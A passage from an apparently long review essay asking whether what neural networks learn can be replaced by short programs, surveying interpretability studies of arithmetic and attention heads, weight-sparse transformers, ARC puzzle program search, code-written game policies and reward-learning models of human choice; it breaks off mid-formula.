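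The Sokoban result is some of the best evidence here that a learned procedure beyond arithmetic can have a short description. It also fits the prediction that the frame of reasoning is compact, because the frame of a search is to extend paths and abandon dead ends. But the researchers describe their reverse-engineering as partial. A program that fully replaced the network would also have to reproduce its choices between competing plans, and those may depend on many more weights that are harder to summarise.

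### Reading a program from the weights

This work takes a lot of expert effort, which language models might be able to take over. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's 17,253 weights as text and name the game the network played, without running any code. Goedecke replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that three lines of Python can do much of the work of identifying the game. The network's inputs correspond to labelled squares on a board, so a map of the largest first-layer weights shows the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

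In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, as the training data for two networks. It had noticed that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which stand for vehicles, behaved differently from the six for animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Opus still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it labelled the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order and misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes that it tried to explain. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy for a network trained on animal photographs, and identified the output for trees as "frog". Most of these tests were single runs, and Opus had no calculator. The results suggest that it read some real structure from the weights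 and filled in the meaning from memory.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on ten reading tasks, such as identifying the environment a network was trained in or finding particular attention heads in a transformer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. The models are useful for this kind of inspection, but recognising a property of a network is much easier than writing a program that can replace the network.

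The strongest result on replacement comes from Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they had Astra write the weights of a Breakout network directly, with no training. They then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. However, Astra had in effect compiled a program into the weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero, whereas in a trained network nearly all of them are. When Astra read trained networks for games that the researchers had designed or adapted, it recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked. In Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but not the rule that the player hits a mole by standing still.

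Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its networks were right 49.6 per cent of the time. Classifying each image by comparing it with the average image of each digit, which takes 7,840 numbers, gives 82.0 per cent. A trained network of the same size as Astra's, with about 26,500 weights, reaches 96.7 per cent. This is what we would expect if a short program can play Breakout but recognising digits requires a large store of detail. However, the test mainly measures what Astra could design without looking at the data.

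### Competing descriptions and hand-picked tasks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite work showing that one circuit can match several algorithms and that one algorithm can match several circuits. They also point out that researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation. Researchers have already disagreed about networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team explained these networks with a general version of the clock algorithm, and that another team later took apart networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

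Examining a network's internal activity can still narrow down which program it runs. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so behaviour alone would hardly have separated them. They then compared the transformers' internal activity on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Transformers based on different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while those based on a sorting program and a counting program scored 0.01.

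This ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to replace a network with code, since any short program that gives the right answers will do. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Researchers picked addition, finding a maximum and most of the MIPS tasks because they already knew how to program them. Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task their networks didn't perform with perfect accuracy, which would exclude almost anything involving perception or judgement. The successes show that training can find a short algorithm where one exists, but not how many abilities have one.

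A fairer test would use a task for which nobody knows a good short program, such as recognising handwritten digits. The trained digit network in the Turing Institute comparison has less than an eighth as many weights as the network that adds modulo 113, so size alone would not rule out taking it apart.

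## Circuits and code substitutes in large language models

### Three accounts of addition

The small networks learned arithmetic because researchers trained them on little else. Large language models learn it while learning to predict text, and the same weights also have to handle everything else in the text. Addition is still a good place to start, because the program for it, `a + b`, is short and well known.

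In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic, mainly Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activations of one part with those from a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to get most answers right.

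Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. Each rule that fits 226 − 68 adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest total. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to such rules. Nikankin and colleagues call the method a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together give mostly right answers, rather than one general procedure. When they silenced the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

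The same neurons help solve an arithmetic problem whether it is written as Python code or as a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined cases where a Llama-3 model solved a problem in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, though the copied activations may simply have carried the answer.

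Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models and found something closer to the clock algorithm of the small networks. In their account, a model represents each number a from 0 to 99 by its position on a line and on four circles, which take T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. That comes to nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each T.

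The line and circles form a kind of helix. When the researchers rebuilt GPT-J's activations from these nine quantities alone and put them back into the model, they restored most of its preference for the right answer. To add 36 and 59, the model would rotate one number's position on each circle by the other's. On the circle of ten, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. These add up to one full turn plus five-tenths of another, so the answer ends in 5.

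Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The part that handles 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this part with the one that handles 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

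These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could be a heuristic, a point on the circle of ten or a step in the last-digit path. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 provides a rough estimate. The accounts mainly disagree over whether such parts belong to one procedure, and the evidence for a single procedure is weaker than the evidence for the shared parts. Nikankin and colleagues think the periodic patterns are only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark think rotation is central, but they could not isolate the step that turns a and b into their sum, and they accept that the clock may be one method among several.

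On any of these accounts, the network uses far more machinery than the task requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J could complete 80 per cent of their addition prompts with 4,587 of its neurons, about 1 per cent of the total. Each neuron has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, so together they have about 38 million. They also fitted a formula with 27 adjustable numbers to each neuron's input. These formulas used about 124,000 numbers in all and kept roughly three-quarters of the performance. The Python expression is five characters long and always right, while GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums of numbers below 100 right. A function can therefore have a very short program even if the network that performs it doesn't use one.

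### Carrying the one

All these sums used numbers that the models read as single tokens. Longer numbers are split across tokens, and the usual method of adding them depends on carrying from one column to the next. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in Olmo-3, an open model with seven billion weights. A simple classifier could read the carry from the model's activations. If the model used that signal as a program uses a variable, switching it from 0 to 1 should change one digit of the answer and leave the rest unchanged. On 64 test pairs, one swapping method produced the predicted answer 12.5 per cent of the time in the fully trained model, and the other never did.

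Dalton notes that the experiments may have intervened in the wrong place, or that the carry may not be a simple on-off signal. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it, with some noise. If so, an on-off swap would be the wrong test. According to Dalton, no earlier work had established that a reasoning model (one trained to write out its working before it answers) uses a conventional algorithm internally.

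Models seem to use explicit procedures more reliably when they write out their working. Dalton found that working written by the fully trained Olmo-3 also made earlier versions of the model more accurate when they read it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a formula for how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. The formula fit two models but not Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic, possibly because it used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt spelled out a digit-by-digit method, Gemini Pro's accuracy followed the formula too.

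A network can learn an explicit carry if its training requires one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only on multiplication, that developed a clear internal carry when a space came before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this does not contradict the findings on large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

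### Python in place of attention heads

Most of what a language model does has no textbook algorithm to look for, so Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write a program for every attention head in four models. For each head, they recorded how much each token drew on the others in simple stories, and gave Claude a summary of these attention weights. Claude then wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention from the text alone, and could revise it once after seeing its best and worst results. The final library had 1,664 programs and cost about $150, or nine cents a program.

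The researchers scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is the head's attention, Â is the program's prediction, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens. If a head puts 70 per cent of its attention on one word and 30 per cent on another, a program that puts everything on the first word scores 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent.

With the best program in the library for each head, the average overlap was 69 per cent in GPT-2, 74 per cent in TinyLlama and 79 per cent in Llama-3B, although an appendix gives lower averages of 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama. For a single head, an overlap of 69 per cent means that the program puts about 18 per cent of the attention in the wrong place, and 79 per cent means about 12 per cent. The programs were a worse fit for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.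 The best program for a head was almost never the one written for it. In TinyLlama, programs had an average overlap of only 28 per cent with the heads they were written for. Much of the success therefore came from having many general patterns to choose from.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16 per cent. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. With 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced, the models did about as well as before on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

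But many of these heads were doing very little. A head's attention must add up to 100 per cent, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often attends to the first token, and a program that does the same is easy to write. Deleting such heads can do as little harm as replacing them. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement had the same effect on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice questions, the two were nearly indistinguishable up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. On perplexity, the more sensitive test, the programs did better than deletion at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. The programs therefore capture something that those two models use, but much less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

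The programs also replace only half of what a head does. One set of weights in a head determines where to look, and another determines what information to copy from there (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). Hayes and colleagues replaced the first set but kept the second, along with all the layers of neurons. In the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million weights, the first set makes up about 11 per cent of the total, so replacing it in a quarter of the heads would remove less than 3 per cent of the network. The programs could also use spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical parser is itself a trained network, so a fair description length would have to include it.

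### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train the network so that its circuits are easy to read. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons do several unrelated jobs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which almost all connections are missing. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually kept fewer weights until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

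The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the activity of everything else in the model at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

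The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A programmer would use the same method. Removing only this circuit severely damaged performance.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Understanding the circuit showed the researchers where this short program would fail. A long list dilutes the average, and they confirmed that the model chooses the wrong ending on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake, which a few lines of code that counted brackets would avoid.

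Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, but only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of what these small models compute remain unexplained.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights from transformers one at a time, noted where each removal changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short Python function to pick out those places in the text. The function still worked on new text for 15 and 10 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the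 non-zero weights still have no short description of this kind. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between the activations of the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model, the ordinary model became more likely to produce the other mark. This method could eventually let researchers read ordinary models through sparse ones, but the results are preliminary.

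### What features leave unexplained

Anthropic's method starts from a trained model and replaces its neurons with a much larger number of "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The procedure has two short steps but relies on stored facts about which state each city is in and what each state's capital is.

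The features don't fully reproduce what the neurons do. The researchers make up the difference with correction terms called error nodes, which they cannot interpret. They also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. They have to record both the corrections and the attention patterns again for each prompt, so the result describes a single computation and can't be run on a new question as a program could. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

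Successful interventions can also mislead researchers. Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113 and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. They seemed to have found and changed the stored fact, but the edit had added a new signal strong enough to override the old one, which was still there. As a result, the model also answered Rome when someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

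### Is full reverse-engineering possible?

Nanda once hoped that researchers could fully reverse-engineer AI models. Wiblin reports in his introduction to the interview that Nanda now considers this "probably dead", because the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome before companies deploy AI systems at or above human level. Nanda still expects partial understanding to be useful for safety when combined with other methods. His judgement is about what researchers can achieve in time, and it leaves open whether short descriptions exist.

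Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They also expect that, even if things go well, their method would produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues the other side. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The essay argues that researchers can observe every weight and activation in a model and repeat any experiment as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a brain. The field is also young, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by the author's guess, and AI agents are starting to do some of the work. As evidence that models settle on concise representations, the essay cites the finding that they store numbers on a helix. That representation is concise, at nine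 quantities per number, but GPT-J uses thousands of neurons to add those numbers.

The argument about AI labour is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that today's best models far surpass, wrote the attention programs for nine cents each and had only one chance to revise each program. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's system tries about 100 candidate descriptions for each weight without any human inspection. Better models and more attempts would probably find good programs for some of the heads that current programs fit badly. But extra labour can't find short programs where none exist. Some heads may depend on thousands of details of word meaning, and even an exhaustive search would find only long programs for those.

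## Program search: which tasks yield when machines look for code

Interpretability researchers look for a program inside a trained network, whereas program synthesis searches for code directly. It can therefore find a short program even if every network that does the task is too tangled to interpret. Only a successful search is conclusive, because a failed one may have been too weak to find a program that exists.

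### A puzzle worked by hand

The best-known test of program search is a set of puzzles called ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Here is a tiny puzzle of the same kind, where 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

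```
first example          second example
1 0 0      0 0 0       0 1 0      0 0 0
0 0 2  ->  0 0 0       2 0 0  ->  0 0 0
0 0 0      2 0 1       0 0 0      1 2 0
```

A search needs a language of basic operations, called primitives. Suppose there are four. `flip` mirrors the grid left to right, `turn` rotates it a quarter turn, `drop` lets every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column, and `swap` exchanges blue and red.

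The search tries the shortest programs first. No single primitive turns the first input into its output, but four of the 16 two-step programs do. Dropping works with either flipping or swapping, in either order. The second example rules out flipping, which would leave the bottom left corner empty. That leaves `swap(drop(grid))` and the same two steps in reverse order, which always give the same answer. With only the first example, the search might have returned a program that flips and gets the next grid wrong.

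This language has 20 programs of one or two steps. A language with 100 primitives has a million three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. Most recent systems therefore use a trained model to propose candidates. Such a model might detect that every coloured cell ends in the bottom row, and propose programs containing `drop` before any others. The system still runs each candidate on the examples and discards those that fail.

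The choice of primitives matters as much as the search, because a puzzle about symmetry may have no short solution in a language without a test for symmetry. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, point out that people have to design these languages by hand, and a language for one kind of task may not suit another. Their system learns its own primitives from examples, then uses gradient descent to improve its first guess at a program. After training on shifting a list by one to five places, it could work out shifts of six to ten, which the ordinary networks they tested could not do. The learned programs are short strings of symbols, but only a trained network can run them, so the network's weights count towards their description length.

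### Writing the program or predicting the answer

A network can also solve an ARC puzzle by predicting the missing grid without writing down a rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights, to write a Python program that fits the examples, and another copy to predict the answer. Both copies learned from the same artificial puzzles, which other language models had made by varying and combining about 100 programs handwritten by the researchers.

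The two copies solved similar numbers of the 400 test puzzles, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. This split changed little when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Writing programs worked better for counting, exact calculation and puzzles that combine several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for looser perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

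The perceptual puzzles also have short programs, even though the split seems to support the prediction that rules are short and judgements are long. Comparing a shape's width with its height takes one line of Python. Li and colleagues also mention ReARC, a collection with a handwritten program for every puzzle in ARC's training set. We would expect such programs to exist, because people made each puzzle by thinking of a rule. The split therefore reflects which programs the model could find more than which puzzles have one.

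A larger search solved many more puzzles. The scaled-down version of the system, which tried a few hundred candidate programs for each puzzle, solved 14 per cent of the test puzzles by writing code. The full version, with 20,000 candidates, solved 38 per cent. The additional puzzles also had short programs, but the smaller search missed them. Fitting the examples was good evidence that a program had the right rule, since only about 9 per cent of the programs that fitted them gave a wrong answer.

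Direct prediction reached 43 per cent after extra training on each puzzle's own examples. A combined system, which used a program if one fitted and otherwise predicted the answer, reached 56.75 per cent, close to the average person's 60.2 per cent. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries in that year's competition using either method alone scored around 40 per cent, and that all the top scores came from combining the two.

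Scores have risen a lot since then. In 2025, Chollet and his colleagues replaced the original puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition's winning entry solved 24.03 per cent of the hidden puzzles and that the 2026 winner, by Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25 per cent. Both entries ran offline on the competition's limited hardware.

### How large the solver has to be

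The program that solves an ARC puzzle is often only a few dozen lines long, but the Llama model that wrote it takes up about 16 gigabytes. Once written, the program runs without the model, so the model's size doesn't count towards the length of that solution. It does count towards the length of a system that can solve unseen puzzles, because each one requires a new program.

Several projects have tried to find out how small that system can be. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) used no neural network. Their system, AlexNot, repeatedly varies programs and selects the ones that best compress the puzzle's grids, with hand-written pattern detectors guiding the search. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 on each. That score would have been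 competitive in 2025 and is far below today's best, but it shows that some of this ability fits into ordinary readable code.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu developed in 2025, uses a network of only 76,000 weights with no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains the network to encode the puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible, then reads off the missing grid. This method is close to the two-part code. It solved about 20 per cent of the original evaluation puzzles, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a graphics card. Because CompressARC creates new weights for each puzzle, it doesn't need to store any, and the whole solver is a short training program.

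Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, needs stored weights, but only seven million. It passes its draft answer through the same network repeatedly, correcting it each time. It solved about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same results from a small ordinary transformer trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, so the repeated correction may not be essential. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

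These results set upper limits on the length of the description needed to solve ARC puzzles at a given accuracy, and those limits are falling. But they apply only to ARC. A language model's billions of weights also store knowledge of other subjects, which is of no use for coloured grids.

### Working out the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. At launch the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to it and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Faisal gives 81.2 per cent, the highest score on the standard setup, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

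The gap between the setups comes from memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A player that predicts what each move will do has some model of the game, which may or may not be a program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examined the notes of GPT-6.2's predecessor, which scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. The notes recorded positions, rules and plans in an invented shorthand. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers stand for coloured mechanisms and their target lengths. ARC Prize calls this algebraic shorthand, not a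 full programming language. Only the model itself can run such notes, and in the adapted setup most of its reasoning is hidden from the testers.

When given a sandbox for running code, the same model wrote real programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize gave its first mid-year award for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays by writing and running Python.

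Code that simulates an environment's rules is called a code world model. WorldCoder, an early example from 2024, writes a Python simulation of its surroundings, corrects it whenever a prediction fails, and plans by trying out moves in it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) applies the idea to the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its system prompts a language model to write a simulation of the game, then checks the simulation by replaying every recorded move. The simulation must reproduce every cell of each 64-by-64 frame. The system also repeatedly prompts the model to replace special cases with general rules. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 of the games.

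In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov tested how much the simulation helped. One version of the system had to maintain only a written description of the game, and others a working simulation. With GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the description alone scored 72.5 out of 100, a simulation without checks scored 69.7, and a simulation with simplification and exact replay scored 74.8. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with either the description alone or the checked simulation. With the checked simulation, it used fewer moves (7,758 against 10,111) but more than three times as much computing, by Rodionov's measure.

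The experiment shows that a strong model gains little from keeping a complete program of the rules. All the versions could run short Python scripts at any time, though, so playing these games may still require some code. The public games were also available before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Programmers wrote the games, so each one had a compact program from the start, and its rules are deterministic. This makes the existence of the simulations less informative than it seems. The achievement was recovering the rules from a few hundred moves. Outside games, nobody can be sure that a short program exists.

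### Programs that play

A simulation predicts what a move will do, but the player still has to search for a good move. Another approach is to write a policy, a program that takes the current state of the game and returns a move directly. The shortest policy for a game can be much shorter than the shortest simulation of it, because a good player may be able to ignore most of what happens on the screen.

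In *Code to Control* (2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues had a language model write Python policies for six Atari video games. After each game, the model saw a record of the play and the score, and revised the program. In Pong, the first versions moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The model then added a line that aims for where the ball will be:

`predicted_ball_y = ball.y + ball.dy * 5`

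Here `ball.dy` is the ball's vertical speed. The same revision also made the paddle follow its target more closely, and in the next game the score rose from −8 to +18, out of a maximum of 21.

The researchers compared these programs with neural networks trained by PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. After 20 million training steps, the networks were better than the programs at Pong, Breakout and Freeway but worse at Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. The scores come from the best game in each run, which favours methods with erratic results, and 72 per cent of the games scored below the best so far. WorldCoder, which plans its moves through a simulation, did worse than the policies on all six games. Ahmed and colleagues note that small errors in a simulation build up the further ahead it is run.

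Other software turned each frame into a list of objects with their types, positions, sizes and speeds, and the programs received that list instead of the screen image. The policy could therefore look up where the ball was. The trial is good evidence that the tactics of these games fit into short programs, but it did not test whether perception does.

The same group also tested simulated robots learning to walk. The language model wrote short formulas for quantities that might matter, such as a joint's speed or a regular rhythm, and an automatic search then found the numbers that turn these quantities into forces on the joints. The resulting controllers combine short, readable formulas with a table of fitted numbers, which is a common compromise. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, refitting the numbers often made a program work again after the physics changed. Refitting failed when gravity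 pulled upwards, because the game then needed a different program.

Text games also avoid the problem of perception. *AutoHarness* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small language model, to write policies for 16 one-player text games, with up to 256 rounds of revision. The programs averaged 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 choosing each move at a high reasoning setting, though GPT-5.2 did better on five games, worse on three, and tied on eight. Running GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640 in total, while running the programs cost almost nothing. The researchers left out two-player games because good policies for them are much harder to write as code. A program that looks ahead would need a model of the game and a way to deal with the opponent, which is the difficulty Shannon faced with chess.

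Coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code by themselves) now attempt much larger games. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tests whether an agent can use its own experiments to develop a program that plays a game without the model's help. The games range from a simple dungeon crawler to StarCraft II and Civilization.

Policies that work from pixels are rarer. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reports on programs that estimate where things are from the image and then choose an action, with a language model revising the code between attempts. In all five categories of game, these programs made more progress than models that played directly. Adjusting a small network's weights on a single game brought only modest gains. The programs do perform a kind of perception, but video games make it easy. A game usually draws the same object in much the same colours and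 shapes each time, so a few lines of code that look for a patch of colour may be enough to find it, which isn't true of a cat in an ordinary photograph.

Program search fails on some games even when the programs don't have to interpret pixels. In *Game2Player* (2026), coding agents wrote policies for 50 games, and the policies received a description of the visible state instead of the image. For seven of the games, no program passed the researchers' checks. Those games may need long programs, or the agents may just have stopped searching too soon.

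Different kinds of search also fail in different ways. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compared three methods, giving each 20 minutes per game. The first tried every valid expression up to a certain size, the second used a coding agent, and the third had the agent sketch a program and used exhaustive search to fill in the details. The third method scored best. The agent alone tested few programs and often committed too early, while exhaustive search alone was good at details but had trouble reaching larger structures.

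### Programs that beat hand-written ones

People could have written the programs in the examples so far themselves, but Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2023, found programs better than any that people had written. It keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to write variations on the best ones, scores each new program automatically and adds the good ones to the collection.

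One problem given to FunSearch was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed loop then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The best function produced 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, and these wasted less space than the standard rule of putting each item in the fullest bin with enough room.

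AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can revise whole programs. One program it produced found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best-known earlier method, from 1969. Another, a short rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. People had worked on both problems for years, but their failure to find a better short program was poor evidence that none existed.

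These tasks suit program search because a computer can score every candidate reliably and with little computation. Rodionov points out that an agent in an unfamiliar environment lacks this advantage, since each trial uses up a move and may do permanent damage. The tasks also have exact numbers as inputs and start from a simple rule that already works fairly well, so the search can improve it in small steps. Easy scoring isn't enough by itself. A computer can also score cat-recognition programs against labelled photographs, but no search has yet found a short one that works as well as a trained network.

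## Formulas and programs fitted to human and animal behaviour

A cognitive model is a program or formula meant to describe how a person or animal behaves. It has to make the same choices as its subject, including the bad ones, whereas a game-playing program only has to play well. Psychologists have written cognitive models for decades, and many are only a few lines long.

### Predicting the next choice

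Many of these models describe learning from rewards. In a typical experiment (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*), people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points each time. The number of points each key gave drifted over 150 rounds, so people had to keep learning. The analysis covered 862 people and about 618,000 choices.

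The classic short model of such learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

V ← V + α(r − V).

V is the reward the learner expects from an option, r is the reward it has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.2 expects 50 points from a key and gets 70. The difference is 20 points, so the expectation rises by a fifth of that, to 54. If the key then gives 30, the difference is −24 and the expectation falls to 49.2.

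A second formula turns expectations into choices:

P(a) = exp(βVₐ) / Σ_b exp(βV_b),

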